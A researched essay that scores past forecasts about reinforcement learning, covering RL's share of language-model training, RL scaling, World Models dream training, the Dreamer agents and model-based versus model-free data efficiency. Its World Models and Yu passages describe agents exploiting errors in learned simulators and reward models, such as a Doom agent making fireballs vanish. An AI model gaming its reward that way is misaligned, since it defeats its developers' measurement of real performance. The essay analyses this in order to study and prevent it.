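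The claim that RL is a small part of training was true of the computation in R1 but not in Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok 4's launch video in July 2025 included a chart suggesting that RL had used about as much computation as pretraining. A few months later, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not reached that point but were not far from it. Laboratories rarely publish the split, so the share for the leading models of 2026 is largely guesswork. Computation is also a poor measure of learning, because RL uses so much of it only because the model must write each attempt in full before receiving any reward.

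Ability is the measure most people care about, and RL can account for most of a model's score or hardly any of it, depending on the test. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced its first reasoning model, o1, reports that the older GPT-4o averaged 12% on the 2024 AIME and o1 averaged 74%. In simulated programming contests, GPT-4o beat 11% of human competitors and o1 beat 89%. But on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the score rose only from 88.0% to 90.8%.

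Such comparisons tend to exaggerate the gains from RL. OpenAI reported that o1 improves with both more RL and more time to think, and a comparison with GPT-4o doesn't separate the two effects. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that several widely cited gains shrank substantially or disappeared when the models had equal budgets and the test questions had not leaked into the training data. The paper argues that RL remains effective but that reports often overstate the gains.

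There is also no unique way to divide the credit between pretraining and RL. R1-Zero gained 62 of its 78 percentage points on the AIME during RL, but the same RL applied to an untrained network would almost certainly have produced a score of zero. Averaging RL's contribution over the two orders, 62 points after pretraining and none before it, gives RL about 31 points and pretraining about 47. That is one reasonable convention among several, but under any of them except the one that puts RL first, RL's share of this score is much more than a cherry.

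### How well RL scales

Ord has also argued that more RL computation will bring disappointing returns. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel repeats Ord's estimate that an improvement equal to that between one numbered GPT model and the next would take about a million times more RL computation. Ord based the estimate on OpenAI's published charts. A hundredfold increase in RL computation took o1 from about 33% to 66% on the AIME, while a hundredfold increase in thinking time typically takes such models from about 20% to 80%. He concluded that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking time does for the same gain. A new GPT generation used about 100 times more pretraining computation, which earlier research had equated with about 1,000 times more thinking time. That is three tenfold increases, so RL would need six, or about a million times more computation.

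The estimate relies on several rough conversions, and the charts mostly show results from one exam and have no numbers on the computation axis. Patel himself says RL on checkable problems has no well-fitted public trend, and complains that optimists about RL rely on the prestige of pretraining's much more regular trend.

The calculation also assumes that only computation improves. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) attributes a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025 to better RL environments, the tasks and automatic checks that models practise on. Despite its title, it predicts further gains from better environments, but only enough to keep progress on its existing trend. If better tasks can replace some of the extra computation, Ord's figure of a million is too pessimistic. By July 2026 Millidge was writing of RL's "ever growing" successes.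 This does not refute Ord's slope, but it makes the slope a poor guide to how soon progress would stop.

Ord's idea that RL improves models less broadly than pretraining may hold up better. Pretraining covers everything people write about, so a larger model used to improve at things its developers had never tested. RL improves performance on the tasks developers choose. DeepSeek's results fit this. It had done little RL on software engineering, and R1 improved little on V3 there. Millidge agrees that RL makes models uneven, but he thinks pretraining generalizes no further than RL and only appears to because its data are so varied.

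### Adding abilities or bringing them out

A defender of the cherry analogy can reply that RL only brings out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. Patel thinks this follows from the arithmetic, because a model that never succeeds gets no useful reward. *DeepSeek-R1* comes close to this view. It credits the "substantial potential" of pretrained models and notes that V3-Base had seen a great deal of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning, so it could already produce plausible solutions for RL to select from.

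Two sets of experiments with small adapters support the defender. An adapter leaves a network's original weights W unchanged and adds a correction. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the correction is γBA, where A and B are two thin matrices and γ is a constant. Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, and the model did as well as when all 8 billion parameters were trained. The researchers had predicted this because about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply at most 320,000 bits, and even a rank-1 adapter has 3 million parameters. In supervised learning on large datasets, small adapters ran out of capacity and learned more slowly.

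Morris and colleagues made the correction much smaller still. Their method breaks each weight matrix into its main directions, U, Σ and V, and recombines them using fixed random matrices Pᵢ, so that W′ = W + UΣ(Σᵢ vᵢPᵢ)Vᵀ. Training changes only the few numbers vᵢ, which many layers can share. Using RL to train 13 such numbers (26 bytes) raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on school-level word problems from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers raised it to 83%.

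Elsewhere the same paper lists this model at 88.2% before any training, a figure taken from another team's evaluation, so part of the jump from 76% may have come from learning the expected answer format. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining, which is why Thinking Machines Lab used Llama for this comparison. But the result also holds across six harder tests, where training 196 numbers produced 87% of the improvement that training the whole network did. That is too few numbers to encode much mathematics, so most of the relevant skill must already have been in the network.

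RL can still enable a model to solve problems that it couldn't solve in practice before. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps, and the pretrained model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will finish about one attempt in 70,000 without a mistake. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model will finish about 60% of its attempts without a mistake, though every step was already within its ability. A distinction between "adding" and "bringing out" ability isn't much use if it treats this as no new ability. Millidge also notes that small changes to the weights can cause large changes in behaviour.

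RL has produced clearer cases of novelty outside language. Patel mentions move 37, which surprised Go experts when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played it against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo had practised against itself, which keeps the success rate near 50% and the information per game near its maximum. RL with a well-chosen opponent can evidently find solutions that no human example contains. It is still unclear whether RL does this routinely in language models. The adapter experiments cannot answer that question, because they measure the size of the change and not whether the resulting solutions are new.

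LeCun's claim came true as he worded it, because it was about information. R1-Zero's rewards carried a few bits per problem, and nothing since has made RL a rival to prediction as a source of raw information. The stronger claim that people often take from the cake analogy, that RL contributes little to what a machine can do, proved false with o1 and R1-Zero. LeCun should not be held to that claim, since he told his audience he wasn't attacking RL, although his picture of a cake with one cherry on it makes the misreading easy.

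### RL as the fine-tuning step

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes the recipe that language-model developers later adopted. The essay mostly catalogues failures. It quotes the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who blamed "credit assignment / supervision bitrate" for much of the difficulty, a complaint close to LeCun's. Near the end, Irpan lists several futures he finds plausible, including "Use reinforcement learning just as the fine-tuning step". Another method would supply a reasonable starting point, so RL would no longer have to begin from random behaviour. His example is the first version of AlphaGo, which learned from human games before RL improved it.

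This prediction came true. The developers of o1 and R1 started from pretrained language models. Millidge argues that RL works on such models, though it struggled in older systems, because most of the learning has already happened, which is essentially Irpan's explanation. Developers now also add "mid-training", a stage of ordinary prediction on examples of the desired behaviour, so that the model succeeds often enough for RL to begin.

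Irpan deserves only moderate credit, because he gave no date or probability and the same list included better hardware, learned rewards and model-based RL. The word "just" is also less accurate now than the rest of his prediction. It fits R1, where RL was a small part of the cost, but not a model like Grok 4, where RL apparently used as much computation as all the earlier training. *RLP* (2025) proposes moving RL into pretraining. If that became standard, RL would no longer be a fine-tuning step.

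## The forecast that skills learned in a simulated "dream" would transfer

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error. A language model can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times at little expense, but a robot breaks objects and wears out its motors as it practises. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber suggested that an agent could practise in a "dream" simulated by its world model instead.

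*World Models* (2018) made this forecast cautiously. It pointed out that training agents in the real world is expensive, and suggested that models which gradually learn to imitate that world "may prove to be useful" for transferring policies to it. The abstract is bolder, and reports training an agent entirely inside its dream and then moving the policy to the "actual environment", which was a video game. Games and simulated tasks are the easier test of the forecast, because researchers can run them as often as they like and measure the score exactly.

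### How the 2018 agent worked

The first of the agent's three parts was an image compressor, a network that turned each 64 by 64 pixel frame into a short list of numbers z and learned to reconstruct the frame from that list. The second was a recurrent network that predicted the next z from the current z, the action and its memory h. It output a mixture of five bell-shaped distributions rather than a single prediction, so it could represent separate possibilities, such as a monster shooting or not shooting.

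The third part was a controller that chose each action with a single linear formula, aₜ = W[zₜ hₜ] + b. In the Doom experiment it had 1,088 parameters, compared with about six million in the other two parts. Ha and Schmidhuber deliberately kept it small because it was the only part that had to learn by trial and error; the other two could learn by prediction, without any reward. They trained the controller with an evolutionary algorithm, which ran 64 versions of it 16 times each and used the scores to generate the next 64.

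The training data came from 10,000 runs of each game in which the agent acted at random.

Accounts of the paper often merge its two experiments. In the first, a car-racing game, the controller trained in the real game, and the model only supplied its inputs. The agent averaged 632 points with the encoded frame z alone and 906 with the predictor's memory h added, just above the pass mark of 900. So prediction gave the controller useful information, but the experiment did not test whether training in a dream can replace training in the real game.

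Only the second agent trained in the dream. It played a scenario from VizDoom, a version of the game Doom for researchers. Monsters throw fireballs across a room, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to a limit of 2,100, or about a minute. An agent passes if it averages more than 750 over 100 consecutive runs. For this experiment the predictor also learned to predict whether the player was about to die, which was enough to calculate the controller's reward. Dream training then ran on the compressed numbers, without drawing any frames.

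The model learned from 10,000 random runs and no other real experience. A random player survives for about 210 steps, so the runs total roughly 17 hours of play.

### What the temperature did

When the predictor generates a dream, it draws each next z at random from its mixture. A temperature setting, τ, controls how random the draw is, partly by raising each component's probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. If the predictor gives a monster a 10% chance of shooting at τ = 1, that chance falls to about one in 3.5 billion at τ = 0.1 and rises to about 13% at τ = 1.15.

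Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier agent on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

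At the lowest temperature, the agent almost never died in the dream but did slightly worse in the game than a player pressing buttons at random. At a temperature of 1.15, it scored lower in the dream than in the game, where it easily exceeded the passing score.

The top row is only partly an example of model exploitation, though it is the usual illustration. At τ = 0.10 the monsters in the dream never shot, whatever the agent did, so the agent had no chance to learn to dodge. The early experiments are a clearer example because the agent learned tricks that don't work in Doom. It found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting during some runs, and when a fireball did begin to form, it moved in a way that made the fireball vanish.

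In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the paper, Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why this happens so easily. First, the agent reaches situations unlike those in the training data, where the model is often wrong, as was also the case with the cup robot. Second, the controller takes the predictor's memory as input, which is like letting a player read the game engine's internal variables. A higher temperature helps because a trick that depends on one precise sequence of predictions stops working when the predictions are noisy. Too much noise makes the dream so hard that the agent learns little, as the result at a temperature of 1.30 suggests.

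### Whether the training was wholly in the dream

The controller received no real reward during training, but someone still had to choose the temperature. Scores in the dream fall steadily as the temperature rises, so a researcher who had only those scores would have chosen 0.10 and got the worst of the five agents in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber call the temperature a setting "we can tune", and the only evidence in favour of 1.15 is the scores from the real game.

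This weakens the claim, but the transfer did not depend on tuning. At τ = 1.00, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the agent still averaged 868. If the spreads in the table are standard deviations over 100 runs, that is a little more than two standard errors above the pass mark. Most of the margin at τ = 1.15 did come from tuning. That setting's lead over 1.00 is about three standard errors, so it was not just the luckiest of the five tried.

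Tuning also took relatively few runs of the game, with 100 test runs for each setting compared with 10,000 runs for the original data. On a physical robot, 500 test runs would be expensive, especially when 200 of them used policies no better than random. It is fair to say that the agent learned to dodge in the dream, but the whole procedure needed more runs of the game after the first 10,000.

Ha and Schmidhuber never trained the same controller in the real VizDoom game, so their results can't show whether training in the dream worked better or took fewer resources than training in the game.

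### Why an accurate model guarantees so little

The simulation lemma is the standard result on whether a sufficiently accurate model makes a policy's dream score trustworthy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits it to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh.

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and at each step the model puts at most a share e of its probability on the wrong next states (a measure called total variation). After t steps these errors can add up to at most te, so the expected reward at step t can be wrong by at most te. Adding up all the steps, with the discount factor γ, gives

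Σ γᵗ · te = γe / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the score in the model can differ from the real score by up to 99, and the highest possible score is 1/(1 − γ), or 100. Even if the model is 99% right at every step, a high score in it therefore guarantees practically nothing about the real score.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this calculation is too pessimistic. After more than 100 steps, te exceeds 1, which would mean that the model had misplaced more probability than exists. They track the share on which the model and reality still agree instead, which is at least (1 − e)ᵗ. This gives a maximum gap of

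1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)),

or about 49.7 in the example. No better bound is possible, because they construct a case that reaches it. In one world the agent collects a reward of 1 for ever, and in the other it has a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state that never pays anything.

Even this improvement isn't enough for dream training, because it applies to a single fixed policy, whereas an agent that trains in the model picks whichever policy looks best there. The model may overestimate that policy and underestimate the one that is actually best, so the loss can be twice as large, about 99.5 out of 100.

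The worst case resembles what happened in Doom. If the danger were constant, surviving 193 steps on average would mean about a 0.5% chance of dying at each step. A model that left out this risk but was otherwise accurate would show the agent surviving to the end almost every time. The bound describes only the worst case, so dream training may still work, but one-step accuracy doesn't prove that it will.

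### How later methods succeeded anyway

One remedy is to start each dream from a situation the agent has really been in and imagine only a few steps ahead. With e = 0.01, the model and reality still agree on at least 85% of the probability after 16 steps. After the 2,100 steps of a full Doom run, the guaranteed agreement is practically zero. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) found that even imagined sequences of a single step can help considerably. It also reports that theory alone could not justify using a model at all, and that the case for short sequences depended on measurements of how well models predict outside their training data.

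An agent that imagines only 16 steps ahead can't account for a reward 500 steps away without a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow the last imagined step. The critic can be wrong too, so shortening the dream can replace some of the world model's errors with the critic's.

A second version of the lemma, explained in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, shows why fresh data helps. It splits the possible gap into the model's average error on its training data and the distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data. In 2018 a random player collected the data, and it rarely survived long enough to see the situations a skilled dodger gets into. If the agent regularly returns to the real game, any trick that works only in the dream fails there, and the failure becomes training data for the model.

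A model can also estimate its own uncertainty, so that training relies on it less where it has little data. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts its imagined sequences this way. Ha and Schmidhuber knew of this approach from PILCO, a 2011 method, and judged that it helps but does not fully solve the problem. Their temperature is a cruder version, since it adds noise everywhere instead of only where the model is uncertain.

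Simulating a dream takes much less computation when the model predicts a compressed version of each frame instead of every pixel. But a compressor trained without rewards has no information about which details matter to the task. The compressors in "World Models" (2018) reproduced the bricks on the walls in Doom but failed to reproduce the road tiles that the racing agent earned points for visiting.

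### The Dreamer series

Danijar Hafner and his colleagues combined several of these remedies in a series of agents called Dreamer. The first version, from 2019, learned simulated control tasks, and the second, from 2020, learned Atari games. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the third, DreamerV3. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2025.

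DreamerV3 compresses each observation into discrete codes. Its model predicts the next codes, the reward and whether the episode will continue. The policy learns only from imagined sequences of 16 steps, each starting from a situation in the agent's records. Meanwhile the agent keeps playing the real game, and the model trains on the new experience. The critic learns mainly from imagined sequences but also from recorded real rewards, which tie its estimates to what happened in the game.

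The simulation lemma gives no useful guarantee that skills learned in a simulated dream will transfer. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 and a one-step model error of 1%, it allows a gap of about 1,108 between the predicted and actual return, even though the largest possible return is about 333.

DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including Atari games, mazes and simulated robots, using the same settings for all of them. It was scored in the actual game or simulator, and in every group it beat PPO, a widely used model-free method. Since its policy had learned only from imagined sequences, the skills must have transferred. Its performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct observations and much less on predicting rewards, which also gives some support to LeCun's view of where learning comes from.

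The best-known result is in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build tools in a randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player has to obtain 12 kinds of item, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent trained on the game found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, without human examples. This measure is generous because an agent counted as successful if it found a diamond at any point in training. The researchers also made breaking blocks easier and let the agent craft items with single commands.

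DreamerV3 also tests a weaker claim than the 2018 experiment did. The Doom agent learned to play entirely in the dream before it entered the game. DreamerV3 alternates between the dream and the game throughout training, so new data from the game keeps correcting errors in the dream.

### Diamonds from recordings

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) returned to the harder test with Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game during training. It had to work from the screen image and use ordinary mouse and keyboard controls.

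Training had three phases. First, a model with two billion parameters learned to predict the recordings, given the players' actions. The researchers then trained it to copy what the players did and to predict rewards for 20 subtasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace. Finally, the agent practised inside the model using reinforcement learning.

Two precautions limited exploitation. A penalty kept the policy close to the human behaviour it had copied, and so, in terms of the second lemma, close to the policy that collected the data. The researchers also trained the model's predictions only on clips drawn evenly from the recordings, because extra clips of successful play would have made the dream too optimistic.

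They tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, with these success rates:

| Item | Copying players, from scratch | Copying, after learning to predict | The same, plus practice in the dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The iron pickaxe result is the best evidence that practice in a fixed dream transfers. The agent's success rate rose by 12 percentage points, though it learned nothing from the real game between the two measurements. The agent also collected seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes, up from none. That is probably not luck either, but the rate is very low.

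Learning to predict, before any practice in the dream, accounts for nearly all of the improvement on the stone pickaxe and more than half of the improvement on the iron one. The comparison is slightly unfair because the agent in the first column saw only the recordings relevant to the tasks. Still, it fits the car-racing result from 2018, in which a predictive model gave the controller useful information. A world model can apparently be worth building even if nobody trains a policy inside it.

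The dream was also far from a copy of Minecraft. The model retained only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. A person playing inside it by mouse and keyboard still completed 14 of 16 set tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model. But an agent could hardly learn a 20-minute plan in such a dream. Dreamer 4 learned the individual steps there and did not have to learn their order, because people supplied it during the tests as a fixed list of 25 prompts.

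### Generated worlds as training grounds

Each model above covered one game or task at a time. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in 2025, generates new worlds that users can explore in real time. If agents could train in such worlds, nobody would have to build or record a separate environment for every skill.

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes the company's first attempts. The agent, which is based on the Gemini language model, learned to use a keyboard and mouse in ordinary video games and research environments. When the researchers put it into photorealistic streets and landscapes from Genie 3, it could find its way to places they named. This is transfer in the opposite direction, from games into a dream, and the researchers present it as a demonstration without giving a success rate.

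In a preliminary experiment, SIMA 2 practised in generated urban worlds and then did better in generated natural ones, mostly at navigation. A reward model based on Gemini scored the attempts. This is progress, but the same generator produced both the training and test worlds, so the experiment showed transfer only between simulated worlds, and the skill might not carry over outside them. The reward model is also learned, which gives the agent a second set of errors to exploit.

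The range of skills is also narrow. Hafner and his colleagues could not compare Dreamer 4's model with Genie 3 because Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button, which are too few controls for an agent to learn to craft a pickaxe.

Some of the most impressive transfer results of 2026 come from a different kind of "generated world", where AI designs the scene and a conventional simulator calculates what happens in it. In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a coding agent writes 3D environments and adjusts their difficulty to the learner's performance, which helped agents perform better in environments they had not seen. *EmbodiedGen V2* (2026) reports that RL in such worlds raised success in simulation from 9.7% to 79.8% and also produced large gains on a physical robot. These results provide little evidence about learned models, because engineers wrote the physics.

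Researchers have also begun to train robot policies inside learned video models. Yu and colleagues list about 20 systems that optimise a policy with a learned model or come close to doing so. They caution that many of these papers report picture quality and a final success rate, which only partly isolate the model's contribution. A reward model or better data selection may explain much of the success. They recommend testing directly how easily a policy can exploit the model. Comparing the two columns of scores from 2018 is a simple test of this kind.

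### A better score without dreaming

As of late 2026, the best result at learning to find diamonds from recordings comes from a method that does not practise in a dream. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced an agent called Mirror, which obtained diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4. That would be a little over 5% of episodes.

Mirror divides the problem differently. Dreamer's model predicts what the screen will show after a given action, and a policy chooses the action. Mirror's video planner predicts what the screen would show next if an expert were playing, and a second network works out which action would produce that change. Mathematically, both are ways of splitting the same joint probability of the next image and the next action:

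p(image, action) = p(image) · p(action | image) = p(action) · p(image | action),

where every term also depends on what the agent has seen so far. The first split is Mirror's and the second is Dreamer's.

The planner makes each new plan from frames the agent has observed, not from its own earlier predictions, so errors do not accumulate. Mirror also doesn't search for a policy that scores well in the model, which removes the usual pressure to exploit the model's errors. However, the planner has to learn what expert play looks like. It did so from 2,946 hours of Minecraft video, on top of the general video its underlying model had already been trained on.

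For the diamond result, the second network learned from recorded actions. In other experiments, it started untrained and learned by trying to follow the planner in the real game. After five hours of play on each task, Mirror had the highest success rate of the methods tested at finding a cave and at building a waterfall. It also became the first agent to learn to make an iron pickaxe through practice without rewards or examples of expert actions.

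Mirror's planner has 14 billion parameters and Dreamer 4 has two billion, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Mirror still weakens the case that training in a dream is the best use of a predictive model. Its planner isn't a world model in the narrow sense that Yu and colleagues describe, because it can't predict what would happen if the agent did something foolish.

### Scoring games and simulated tasks

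The 2018 forecast is too vague to score as worded, because no result could disprove the claim that a model "may" prove useful. The experiment supports the firmer claim that skills learned inside a learned model transfer to the actual environment. That claim proved true for games and simulated tasks. DreamerV3 is the strongest evidence because it covers so many tasks, while Dreamer 4 is the strictest test because it learned without access to the game.

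Ha and Schmidhuber also deserve credit for describing a loop in which the agent plays, the model learns from the new data, the controller trains in the improved model, and the cycle repeats. DreamerV3 follows much the same plan. But their claim that more complicated tasks require this loop failed, because Dreamer 4 learned a much more complicated game from a fixed set of recordings. They were thinking of agents that have to explore for themselves, whereas human players had already done the exploring for Dreamer 4.

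It is too early to judge the even stronger claim that a dream can replace a complex environment altogether. A success rate of 0.7%, with people supplying the order of the steps, is only weak early support for it.

Yang (2026) makes a more ambitious version of the forecast in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*. She argues that where real attempts are slow or expensive, agents should do most of their training and testing in world models and use the real world only occasionally, for new data and final checks. Her main premise is that RL has produced superhuman agents where attempts are quick and inexpensive, as in Go or competition mathematics, and that the time and money attempts require hold it back elsewhere. In machine-learning engineering, for example, a single action may be a training run that takes days. By the time its reward arrives, the policy may have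 changed so much that the reward is a poor guide to improving it.

This is a good argument for wanting a world model, but it doesn't show that an adequate one can be built. Expensive domains also have the least data to learn from, and a model is most likely to be wrong where data is scarce. Successes in games don't show that a model would be adequate in those domains, because games are easy to run and an agent can train in Minecraft itself without a simulated dream of it. Yang's version of the forecast is not yet due for expensive domains other than robotics.

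## The forecast that learned models would cut the data needed

The main practical argument for world models in the late 2010s was that they would make RL more data-efficient. A well-known example of RL's very poor data efficiency came from a video game.

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues compared people with DQN, DeepMind's model-free agent, on the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After about 924 hours of practice, DQN scored less than a tenth as much as a professional games tester who had practised for two. They argued that people do better because they build models. A new player quickly works out what causes what, and already knows about objects, danger and goals. People can also switch at once to a different goal, such as getting the lowest possible score,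 whereas DQN would have had to train again.

Two years later, Irpan included "Model-based learning unlocks sample efficiency" in his list of plausible futures for RL. Rainbow, a leading model-free agent of the time, needed about 83 hours of play per game before its median score across 57 Atari games reached the human level. Irpan thought good models would fix many problems like this, but he wrote of model-based RL, "Everyone wants to do it, not many people know how." In his experience, models of a few numbers, such as joint angles, sometimes worked, but models of images were usually too hard to learn.

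Model-based methods could become far more data-efficient without staying ahead of model-free methods, which were improving too. The expectation of a lasting lead was usually implicit. For example, Babaeizadeh and Erhan (2021), in *Evaluating Design Trade-offs in Visual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, stated as a given that model-free systems need a vast number of attempts and that learning a model reduces the interaction needed.

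Most of the evidence comes from Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. The human tester had the same practice time. The usual score is (agent − random) / (human − random), so 0% means random play and 100% means the tester's result.

### A model of what matters for choosing moves

DeepMind's MuZero (2019) extended AlphaZero to games whose rules the program had to learn. In the 2021 essay *EfficientZero*, the forum writer 1a3orn explains that MuZero doesn't predict the whole screen because most of the detail is irrelevant to planning, as clouds are to a self-driving car.

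MuZero instead converts the recent frames into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. From a hidden state and an action, a second network predicts the next hidden state and the reward r. A third predicts which actions look promising (p) and how much reward will follow (v). To choose a move, the program imagines many sequences of actions and explores the promising ones further. The actions it explores most often form an improved policy, π, and training moves p towards it. The total penalty is

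L(u, r) + λ₁L(π, p) + λ₂L(z, v),

where each L measures the gap between a target and a prediction, u is the actual reward, z is an estimate of future reward based partly on recorded play, and the λs are weights. Nothing in this formula compares the hidden state with the screen, so the model is free to ignore the scenery.

Rewards are so scarce that two hours of play contain too few to train a model. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, a version of MuZero with three changes.

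Their most important change was to add a penalty for differences between the predicted next hidden state and the one computed from the actual next frame. Every frame then supplies a target of at least a few hundred numbers, whether or not the agent scores. They also had the model predict the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each one. In Pong, for example, it is easy to predict that the ball will get past a paddle that isn't moving, but hard to predict the exact frame in which the opponent will score. Finally, they corrected for old recordings, in which a less skilled version of the agent made choices it would no longer make.

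EfficientZero's median score across the 26 games was 116%. According to 1a3orn's essay, the median falls to 34% without the extra penalty, 55% without the summed rewards and 86% without the correction for old data.

Modeling only what matters was therefore not enough, at least when data was limited. Babaeizadeh and Erhan had found something similar earlier in 2021. Their agents generally performed better when they had to predict more of the next image, and the accuracy of their reward predictions was less closely related to performance.

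The forecast that model-based methods would become far more data-efficient came true, at least in games. SimPLe, a model-based agent from 2019, had a median of only 14% on Atari 100k, so the improvement took about two years. Irpan's suggestion also came true, even with images, which he considered the hardest case. The comparison with Rainbow's 83 hours is less exact, because Atari 100k leaves out the games that are hardest to explore.

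### The model-free agents catch up

Model-based agents had not held a steady lead even before EfficientZero. Ye and colleagues mention that other researchers matched SimPLe just by retuning Rainbow. The best agent just before EfficientZero was the model-free SPR, with a median of about 41%.

EfficientZero's lead lasted about a year and a half. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, a model-free agent with a much larger network than usual. It makes eight training updates for every action and periodically resets part of the network, which keeps it from overfitting to its early experience. The table compares BBF with EfficientZero and a newer model-free agent from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The interquartile mean is the average of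 the middle half of all runs, so a few games with very high scores can't dominate it.

| Agent | Kind | Interquartile mean | Median | Games above the human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero (2021) | Model-based | 102.0% | 111.6% | 14 of 26 |
| BBF (2023) | Model-free | 104.5% | 91.7% | 12 of 26 |
| Chen and colleagues' agent (2026) | Model-free | 107.0% | 104.5% | 14 of 26 |

(EfficientZero's median is slightly lower here than in its own paper because the figure comes from Schwarzer and colleagues.)

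EfficientZero and BBF perform about equally well. BBF is ahead on one average and behind on the other, and EfficientZero's figures come from only three runs per game. BBF needs much less computing power. It uses half of one GPU for ten hours, while EfficientZero uses four GPUs and about 512 CPU cores for eight and a half hours.

It is debatable whether BBF works without a model. During training it learns to predict its own future hidden states, using a penalty that Schwarzer and colleagues call extremely similar to EfficientZero's. Both agents took the idea from SPR, and BBF performs substantially worse without the penalty. BBF counts as model-free because it never uses these predictions to plan or to generate practice data. The benefit that researchers expected from planning seems to have come largely from learning to predict.

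Irpan's list of futures also included this possibility, under the heading "Add more learning signal", and he described it as adding more cherries to LeCun's cake. That item explains the Atari results better than his item on model-based learning does.

On Frostbite, the model-free agent, BBF, scored far higher than EfficientZero, which learns a model. The tester scored 4,335 points, BBF 2,385 and EfficientZero 296. BBF therefore got about 54% of the way from random play to the tester's score, and EfficientZero about 5%. This doesn't refute Lake and colleagues, because they meant models rich in causal and prior knowledge, and neither agent learned the game as quickly as the tester. Their claim that human-like learning needs such models can't be judged yet, but EfficientZero's score shows that just having a learned model is clearly not enough for human-like learning.

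Later Atari results haven't restored a clear lead for either side. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported that its model-based successor to EfficientZero beat DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks and matched or exceeded the best earlier agents in each domain, including Atari. Yet *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview from the end of that year, still named BBF as the best on Atari 100k. Chen and colleagues' agent had a higher interquartile mean than every other agent in their comparison, but they left out both versions of EfficientZero.

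Model-free methods can also still improve. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, averaged the estimates of five BBF networks and raised the interquartile mean from 84% to 96%. Both figures are below BBF's published score because the team was limited to two updates per action. Making a single network five times larger lowered the score to 72%.

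### Simulated robots

In continuous control, the agent sets amounts, such as the force at each joint of a simulated robot, instead of pressing buttons. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) compared agents after a million steps of practice on each task. They write that model-based RL has "often struggled to meaningfully outperform" model-free methods, though in their results this depends heavily on the test.

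| Benchmark | Best model-free agent | Best earlier planning agent | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym (simple simulated bodies) | 1.46 | 0.62 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, without hands | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

Scores can be compared within a row but not between Gym and the other benchmarks. Model-free agents did much better than the earlier planners on Gym but worse on humanoids, the most complicated bodies.

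MRS.Q, Chang and colleagues' own agent, is something of a hybrid. They started from MR.Q, a model-free agent that learns to predict the next state only to form a better internal representation. When they let MR.Q plan with these predictions, its Gym score fell from 1.46 to 0.67, although its model was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, an agent that usually benefits from planning.

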